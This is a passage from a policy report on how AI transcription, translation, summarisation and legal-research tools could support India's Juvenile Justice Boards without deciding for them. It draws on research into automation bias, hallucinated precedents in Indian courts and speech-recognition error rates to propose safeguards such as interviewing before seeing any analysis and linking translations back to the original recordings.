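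A meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) suggests that the Allegheny result was not due to chance. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were mostly in tasks that involved a decision. But when people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both. A Board that has met the child, visited the home and read the full reports may know enough to correct a tool. If it reads only a program's summary of the reports and sees the child for ten minutes, it will know much less than the hotline staff did.

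### Professionals who use language models

A language model gives reasons with its answers, which might help a reviewer spot mistakes or might make the mistakes more persuasive. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can write cases with known answers. In a 2025 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 92 doctors decided how to treat patients in invented cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only the usual references.

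In a trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) trained doctors to use AI, then had some of them diagnose written cases with the help of GPT-4o. These doctors scored 71 per cent, against 43 per cent for those without it. In a second trial there, the researchers secretly put errors into the model's advice on three of six cases. Doctors who received the faulty advice scored about 73 per cent over all six cases, against about 85 per cent for doctors who received correct advice. Both groups had completed about 20 hours of training, which included checking AI output. The training evidently did not fully protect them from faulty advice, although untrained doctors might have done even worse.

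The second trial does not show how often AI misleads doctors in practice, because the researchers planted far more errors than a good model makes. In everyday use the benefits may outweigh the mistakes. Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi and found that clinicians with a language model checking their work made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. The clinicians wrote their own notes first, and the model then flagged possible problems. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, took part in the study, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

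Results in law are also mixed. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned law students to do legal tasks with a reasoning model, with a specialised legal tool that retrieves real sources, or without AI. Both tools generally made the work better and faster. But the reasoning model introduced some invented material, while students with the specialised tool produced about as much of it as students without AI.

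People can also fail to get good answers from a capable model. In a trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues published in 2026, language models identified the relevant conditions in about 95 per cent of medical scenarios when the researchers gave them the full text. Members of the public who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, often because they left out important details. Magistrates have a different task, but one who typed three sentences about a boy into a chatbot would have the same problem.

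All these trials used older models. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, so reviewers have fewer to catch. That may also give reviewers less reason to look for mistakes, as it did for the recruiters.

### Invented precedents in Indian courts

On 19 August 2025 a trial judge in Vijayawada, Andhra Pradesh, cited four precedents that did not exist, having failed to make a check that would have taken minutes. The case was a land dispute, and the defendants had asked the court to strike out a report by a lawyer it had appointed to inspect the property. The judge cited the precedents in refusing that request. One of the citations, as the higher courts reproduce it, gives the year as 1071.

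According to the Andhra Pradesh High Court's *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*, the judge explained that she had used an AI tool for the first time, believed that the cases it gave her were genuine and relevant, and put them into her order. She looked them up only after the High Court asked about them, and found nothing in the law journals or official databases. The Indian Express' *AI ‘hallucination’ again in a court order, SC talks of ‘institutional concern’* explains that such tools predict what a citation should look like and assemble names, volumes and page numbers in a familiar format. The citations therefore looked like the real ones she had read throughout her career, apart from the odd date.

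In January 2026 Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari of the High Court accepted that the trial judge had acted in good faith and let her order stand. He reasoned that a false citation is no ground for setting aside an order if the judge has stated and applied the law correctly. The defendants appealed, and on 27 February the Supreme Court of India took a much harsher view in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026). It declared that basing a decision on invented judgments is misconduct, not merely an error in decision-making, and barred the trial court from relying on the inspection report for the time being. It also issued notice to the Attorney General, the Solicitor General and the Bar Council of India, and appointed a senior advocate, Shyam Divan, to help it examine the consequences and who should be accountable.

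The Supreme Court of India went further on 2 July in another case, *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026). A company law tribunal in Mumbai had opened insolvency proceedings against a company over a loan guarantee, relying on six precedents. Three did not exist. The other three citations led to real judgments, one of them under the wrong name, but the paragraphs the tribunal attributed to them were invented. Someone who checked only whether the cases existed could have missed this. The bank said that its lawyers had not cited any of the six and that the tribunal had found them in its own research. The appellate tribunal then listed all six in its judgment without noticing anything wrong.

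The Supreme Court set aside both decisions. It held that a decision relying on false material "is no decision in the eyes of the law", whether the material affected the result directly or indirectly. Tilhari's approach would spare the parties a new hearing when the outcome was right anyway. The Court's stricter rule gives judges more reason to check citations and relieves the losing side of proving that the false ones changed the result. But somebody still has to notice them, and in this case nearly two years passed between the tribunal's order and the Supreme Court's judgment.

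A misleading summary of a child's life is much harder to detect than an invented precedent, because every sentence in it may have some basis in the file. If trained judges sometimes skip the easiest check, confirming that a cited precedent exists, a Board will probably miss more of the errors that take judgement to find.

### Policies that rely on human oversight

In a 2022 review, Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some ban fully automated decisions, some preserve officials' discretion to override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human involvement, for instance from trained staff who understand the tool. Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies can make things worse, because a government may adopt a dubious tool on the promise that a person will catch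 its mistakes. When the person doesn't, the blame falls on a front-line official who had little say in choosing the tool.

The Allegheny studies suggest that Green is somewhat too pessimistic about people's abilities, since the workers studied caught some errors under real working conditions. His objection to the policies is stronger. A law can require a human reviewer without giving that person more time or better information, and Green would make agencies show that oversight works before they rely on it. In the *Pooja Ramesh Singh* judgment, the Supreme Court of India called for a human in the loop at every stage of adjudication, although the human members of two tribunals had already missed the false precedents in that case.

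## How could software support the Board without deciding for it?

If software lists the reports missing from a child's file, the Board can check the list in a few minutes. A software translation of an interview takes longer to check, because someone who speaks the child's language has to compare it with the recording. The Board can't check a maturity score, because nobody knows what the right score would be. How far software can safely help therefore depends largely on how easily the Board could catch its mistakes and how an uncaught mistake would affect the child.

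### Deadlines, documents and legal research

A simple calendar program can keep track of deadlines without AI. In the Karnataka case it would have shown the social investigation report as overdue in November 2021, three months before the report arrived. With a reminder, the magistrate would learn of a delay early enough to ask for another officer, though a reminder cannot give a probation officer the time to write a report. The program could also show a hurried Board, such as the one in Gurugram, how much time it has left.

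If a clerk enters a boy's year of birth as 2009 instead of 2010, he may appear to be 16 when he is 15, and the Board may begin an assessment that the Act does not allow. A member can catch the error by comparing the entry with the school certificate.

Software could also check that the file is complete. Besides the reports already described, NCPCR expects the Board to consider an individual care plan, which a probation officer or voluntary organisation prepares after talking to the child and the family. The Board's order must also mention the right to appeal. When the police accuse several children of the same offence, each needs a separate assessment, so a program could warn the Board if a report in one child's file bears another child's name. But such a program can only confirm that a report exists. The two-line expert report from Chhattisgarh would have passed, and a completed checklist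 might have made the Board less likely to notice how little the report contained.

A language model could help a magistrate in a small district find rulings she has never heard of. Even the Gujarat High Court's strict policy allows this if she verifies the results, according to Business Standard's *Gujarat HC bars use of AI for decision-making, drafting of judgment*. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues tested commercial American legal research tools that retrieve real documents. Between 17 and 33 per cent of the answers, depending on the tool, contained false claims or claims that the cited source did not support. They ran the tests in 2024, and newer tools are probably better. The dangerous error for a child would be a real judgment cited for the wrong rule, such as that a Board must follow its expert. The magistrate can catch this by reading the cited paragraph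 in the judgment itself.

### Transcribing an interview

A written record would let the child's lawyer and an appeal court see what the child actually said. Typing one by hand takes five to eight hours for each hour of audio, according to Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2025), in *ASR Under the Stethoscope*, so speech recognition software has an obvious attraction. Researchers usually measure its accuracy by the word error rate:

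word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Kumar and colleagues tested eight speech recognition systems on 162 conversations between patients and doctors or therapists at an Indian psychiatric hospital. They recorded the conversations on mobile phones in busy wards and consulting rooms, conditions probably close to those of a Board's interview. The most accurate system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a word error rate of 18.5 per cent in Hindi. A typical Hindi recording contained about 4,200 words, so its transcript would have nearly 800 errors.

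Other tests gave lower rates. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on telephone conversations among more than 36,000 speakers of 15 languages. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) compared four systems on a mixture of existing test recordings. The table gives the best overall system's rate for the telephone and psychiatric tests, and the lowest rate for each language in the mixed recordings.

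| Language | Telephone conversations | Mixed test recordings | Psychiatric interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5% | 14% | 19% |
| Kannada | 16% | 27% | 35% |
| Bengali | 6% | 20% | Not tested |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the systems differed and because Bhogale and colleagues accepted alternative spellings as correct. Even so, a Board in Karnataka should expect many more errors than one in Delhi. In the telephone test, the same system's error rate was 21 per cent in Bhojpuri, the main language of the district where the Bihar case arose, and 25 per cent in Maithili.

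Several conditions that raise the error rate are common when a Board interviews a child. Bhogale and colleagues found that Amazon's system got about 10 per cent of words wrong in utterances longer than five seconds, but 19 per cent in those shorter than two seconds. A frightened boy may give only short answers. Error rates were also higher for speakers aged 18 to 22 than for those over 46. They were especially high for people who had moved to another region, such as Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu, for whom the rate was 55 to 65 per cent. Kumar and colleagues, using a less accurate system, found higher error rates for patients than for their doctors, and for patients without a degree than for graduates.

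Children's speech is also hard for software to transcribe. *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children* (2025) reports an error rate of 22 per cent for Whisper, an OpenAI system, on English-speaking pupils in grade 10, who are usually 15 or 16. *Automated evaluation of children's speech fluency for low-resource languages* (2025) found that systems without special training did poorly on children, and worst in Tamil. For *SingaKids* (2025), a language tutor for children, developers cut Whisper's error rate on Tamil-speaking children from 13.7 to 7.9 per cent by training it on more Tamil speech. None of these tests involved Indian teenagers accused of a crime, so a court would need to run its own.

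The word error rate also counts every word equally. In one of the test passages in *SITAR* (2026), a traveller has decided not to take a flight. Leaving out the word "not" would reverse his decision in the transcript, but one missing word in a 19-word passage is an error rate of only about 5 per cent, the same as the best Hindi figure in the table.

Speech recognition software can also make a child sound more fluent than he was. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) describes a recording of a Dutch child that broke off partway through a word, which the program wrote in full. This is harmless or even useful for most purposes, but a Board may need to know that a boy hesitated or never finished his answer, since he may not have understood the question. One system that Kumar and colleagues tested also added many words that nobody had spoken. A member who attended the interview might notice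 a nonsensical phrase, but would probably miss a sensible sentence that the child never said, especially weeks later.

### Translating it

If the child and the Board do not share a language, translation adds its own errors. In *IndicDBBench* (2026), native speakers checked machine translations of English questions and estimated that the meaning had changed in 5 per cent of the Hindi translations, 7 per cent of the Tamil, 10 per cent of the Telugu and 13 per cent of the Marathi. These were short written questions for searching databases, so a child's spoken answers could be harder to translate. The study also tested an automatic quality score meant to flag bad translations. In every language except Marathi, it missed at least three-quarters of the estimated errors. A Board therefore could not rely on an automatic score to confirm that a translation was good.

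Speakers who correct themselves are particularly hard for software to translate. In *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026), human reviewers marked more than 3,000 errors in machine translations of speech, and about half came from features such as hesitations, repetitions and self-corrections. Self-corrections caused most of the drop in quality. A program may therefore mistranslate a boy's most important statements, such as "I wanted, no, they wanted me to go."

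Many Indian languages let a speaker leave out the subject when the context makes it clear. English usually needs one, so a translation program has to infer it. *BaatCheet* (2026), a study of dialogue translation in Indian languages, warns that the usual automatic measures do not fully capture such omissions.

United States authorities rejected a Pashto-speaking refugee's asylum claim, possibly because a program had mistranslated a pronoun. She had told interviewers that she went through a certain event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention companions. Techdirt's *How Refugee Applications Are Being Lost In (Machine) Translation* reports that a translator who later read the documents found that the program had changed "I" to "we". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 532* lists the program's role as alleged.

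### Summaries, draft reasons and scores

A busy Board may want software to summarise the reports on a child, which can be long. The clearest error rates for such summaries come from medicine. Elham Asgari and colleagues (2025) had doctors check almost 13,000 sentences that language models had written from medical consultations. About 1.5 per cent contained invented material, and the doctors considered 44 per cent of these inventions serious. The models also omitted relevant material from about 3.5 per cent of the sentences in the transcripts. At that rate, a model summarising 300 sentences would leave out something relevant about ten times. Omissions are the greater danger for a Board, because a member could check every statement in a summary against the reports and still not notice what was left out.

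British social workers already use software that transcribes and summarises their conversations. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied 39 of these social workers in 17 local authorities. The study gives no error rate but describes serious mistakes. According to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by a British advocacy group, some official records contained false warnings that a person was thinking of suicide. NCPCR suggests that a Board's report consider whether a child has suicidal tendencies, so a mistake like that could go straight into a preliminary assessment.

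A summary can also mislead through its choice of words. In a 2025 study, Sam Rickman changed only the gender in the case notes of 617 people receiving adult social care in England, then used language models to summarise both versions. Google's Gemma model used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men than for women with identical needs. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. An Indian court could test a tool the same way by changing the religion or caste in a child's records.

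Summaries can still be useful despite these risks, but a program could instead index the reports, listing each passage about violence at home, schooling or drug use with its page number. Members would still have to read the reports, though they could find a passage again in seconds.

Draft reasons written by software are more dangerous, because they can influence the person who edits them. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side argued for that side more often, and their opinions in a later survey had moved towards it. A magistrate who edits a draft that favours transfer might end up more convinced that the child should be transferred than if she had started with a blank page.

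She could instead write the order herself and then let software check it. The program could warn her that she had given no reasons on one parameter or had not mentioned the social background report. It could also flag a quotation from the child that should not be in the order, or an accusatory word, which the Act's principles forbid. She could check each warning against her own text and accept or dismiss it.

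The Board could confirm that a program had used the right file to score a child's maturity, but not that the score was correct, so the assessment should not include such scores.

### One boy's file

Deepak is a hypothetical 16-year-old boy whose family moved from Uttar Pradesh to Bengaluru. The police allege that he threatened a shopkeeper with a knife during a robbery, an offence with a minimum sentence of seven years. Deepak speaks Hindi, and the Board works in Kannada and English. A psychologist asks him why he left home at 14 to live at a garage with two older men, taking care not to ask about the robbery. He answers, "Jaane ko kaha tha."

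Word for word, this means "had said to go", without stating who said it or who was to go. After that question, a Hindi speaker would normally understand it as "I was told to". A program that wrongly treats Deepak as the person who "had said" could translate it as "I had said I would go", and then reword that as "I decided to".

The mistake mainly distorts the assessment of the circumstances of the alleged offence, which include any control adults had over the child. Such control is more likely if the child said "I was told to" than if he said "I decided to". The mistake also affects the assessment of mental capacity, because the NIMHANS form lists difficulty standing up to peers as a possible impairment. It has little effect on the assessment of Deepak's physical capacity or his understanding of consequences.

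Later steps could make the translation error worse. A summary might describe Deepak as having "left home by choice at 14", and a draft order might call him "independent and mature for his age". A member who read all three documents would find that they agreed, and might not realise that the agreement came from one mistranslated answer.

Errors also build up from step to step. Suppose transcription keeps the meaning of 95 per cent of a child's answers, translation keeps 95 per cent of those, and a summary keeps 97 per cent of what remains. About 87.5 per cent of the answers (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.97) then survive all three steps, so about one in eight reaches the Board with its meaning changed or lost.

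Many checks would miss the mistake in Deepak's file. The Hindi transcript is perfect, so its word error rate is zero. The English translation is grammatical and plausible, so it might well get a good automatic quality score. The summary matches the translation, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the mistake either. The social investigation report might raise a doubt if his mother had told the probation officer that an uncle sent him to the garage. Someone could also read the translation back to Deepak in Hindi, though he might be too frightened to correct an official.

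The most reliable check is for a Hindi speaker to listen to the question and answer on the original recording. That would show what Deepak said, but not whether it was true. The Board would still have to ask who told him to go and whether he could have refused.

### Interview first, analysis later

The Board can protect its judgement by changing the order of its work. Before the interview, members would read the reports written by people and use the software only to track deadlines and identify missing documents. They would then interview the child, with his lawyer present, and each write a provisional finding on every parameter. They would see an index, a summary or any other software analysis only after recording these findings. Writing separately would also record the social workers' views before the magistrate could influence them.

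Experiments give this order some support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrate content while keeping its flavour. A simulated AI offered advice that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received the advice with an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

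Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to a court's. Participants judged defendants in invented criminal cases and saw an assessment, supposedly from an AI system, either before or after making their own judgement. Wrong assessments made participants less accurate, particularly when shown first.

Judging first can also make people ignore good advice. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and considered the AI less useful. They did not take longer. A Board that had already made up its mind might likewise dismiss a program's correct warning that school records suggested an intellectual disability. Members should therefore have to answer each warning in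 writing, with a page reference.

All these participants worked alone on short tasks with known answers, and none was assessing a real child. The results support the order of work but do not show how much it would improve a Board's decisions.

### Keeping a way back to the child's words

The Board should keep the original recording and link each translated passage to its place in it. In maze-solving experiments, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice when the explanations made the advice easier to check. A link to ten seconds of audio makes a translation much easier to check, while a paragraph about why the program chose its wording does not.

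The child's lawyer should receive the recording, transcript, translation and any summary, with enough time to compare them. The Supreme Court of India's draft regulations would require courts to tell the parties when a tool materially assists with a document. The lawyer has a strong motive to look for errors that hurt the child and, having attended the interview, may remember what the child said. But the lawyer will rarely report a mistake that helps the child, so the Board also needs its own reviewer.

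Members should cite the recording or the original report, never the summary, for each fact in their written reasons. Someone who did not write the order should then open every citation and read the passage, because a real source may not contain the words attributed to it, as happened in the company law case.

The court should also log which version of the program it used, the input, the output and any changes people made. Researchers could study the faulty scores in Allegheny County only because they could compare the scores screeners had seen with the correct ones. If a court discovered a fault in its translation software, it could use such a log to find every child whose file the fault had affected.

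### Testing the reviewers and withdrawing the tool

A reviewer who finds no errors may be working with an excellent program or may have stopped paying attention. Planting known errors helps to show which. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Errors are easiest to miss when they are rare. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers searching pictures for a hidden object missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent of the time when only one in a hundred did.

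The most useful planted errors for a Board's reviewers would resemble the one in Deepak's file. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a similar test of an automated checker, using changed names and numbers, missing information and reversed meanings. There, the same model translated the text and scored the translations, and the researchers acknowledge that it might favour its own work. A court that wanted an automated second check should use a different model for it.

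Courts should plant errors only in invented files or copies of closed ones, because an error left in a live file could help send a child to an adult trial. They would also need to pool the results, because small tests are imprecise. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the reviewer's true success rate could still be from about 70 to 99 per cent.

Someone must also have the authority to stop using the tool. In 2017, the Chicago Tribune reported that the child welfare agency in Illinois had abandoned a program that estimated that more than 4,000 children had at least a 90 per cent chance of death or serious injury, yet missed some who did die. India's draft regulations let a committee of judges suspend a system, but the committee only has to meet once every three months, as long as an entire preliminary assessment should take. The Board's magistrate should be able to withdraw a tool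 on the day she discovers a serious error, and return to human interpreters and paper files.

### Keeping children's records confidential

Records in these cases can contain a child's psychiatric history, accounts of abuse within the family and the names of other children. Section 74 of the Act prohibits publishing anything that could identify a child accused of an offence. NCPCR lists confidentiality throughout the judicial process among the Act's principles, along with a rule that neither a child nor anyone acting for him can waive his rights. So a parent's signature on a software company's consent form should not be enough to let the company use the child's file.

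India's general data protection law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, offers limited help because it exempts courts and similar bodies from most of its duties when they need personal data for their judicial work. They must still keep the data secure. The draft court regulations would require written authorisation before a court sent sensitive data to an outside system. A magistrate who pastes a boy's social investigation report into a public chatbot would break that rule if it were adopted, and already breaks the policy in Gujarat.

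A child can still be identified after their name is removed. The Supreme Court called the boy in the Gurugram case "Bholu", but anyone who had followed the news could work out which school he attended. In a small town, saying that a 17-year-old taught maths to a neighbour's daughter could identify him just as easily. In a recording, a child's voice could also identify them.

Courts could avoid sending files outside by running software on their own computers, but they would lose some accuracy. In the telephone tests by Bhogale and colleagues, the best openly available system had an error rate of 8 per cent in Hindi, against 5 per cent for the leading commercial one. The two were about equal in Maithili, but in Bhojpuri the open system's rate was 35 per cent against 21. A Board in a Bhojpuri-speaking district would probably do better with a human interpreter than with either system.

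Keeping recordings and logs also conflicts with the Act's principle of erasing children's past records, since the logs might remain after the file they describe is erased. A sensible rule would be to seal the recordings and logs until all appeals have ended and then erase them with the rest of the record, keeping only anonymous counts of errors. Sealing is also important because an interview may contain something incriminating.

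### Does checking use up the time saved?

The strongest practical objection to all this is that a Board with hundreds of pending cases will not do it, or will do it and save no time. Parker (2026) argues in *Scribe and prejudice?*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that transcription tools could give social workers considerably more time with people, but that unreviewed output could have serious consequences. According to the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, the British study also found that social workers differed widely in what they thought human review involved, so if review is left to each busy professional, some will hardly do it.

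Whether a tool saves time depends on what it replaces. *Halving transcription time* (2025) found that correcting a machine's draft took about half as long as typing a transcript by hand. Typing a 26-minute interview, the typical length of the Hindi recordings from the psychiatric hospital, would take 2 to 3.5 hours, so the saving could exceed an hour. But the study covered only 12 interviews in standard German. A transcript in Kannada with an error in every third word might take longer to correct than to type afresh. A Board that makes no transcripts now would save no time by introducing them, although it would gain a better record.

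A reviewer can listen to every answer that an order relies on. Twelve answers of half a minute each would take six minutes. This would catch the mistake about why Deepak left home if the Board relied on that answer, but it would miss a helpful answer that the program had garbled and everyone then ignored. The reviewer should therefore also check some answers at random. If 5 per cent of a file's translations are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in *n* random answers is about 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 64 per cent for 20 answers and 95 per cent for 60.

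These figures suggest using software mainly for routine work. Calendars and document checks would save time at little risk in all of a Board's cases, including the many petty and serious offences that never lead to a preliminary assessment. The Board could spend some of the time saved on interpreters and on listening to recordings in the few cases that could end in an adult trial. If checking a tool takes longer than doing the work by hand, the Board should not use that tool.
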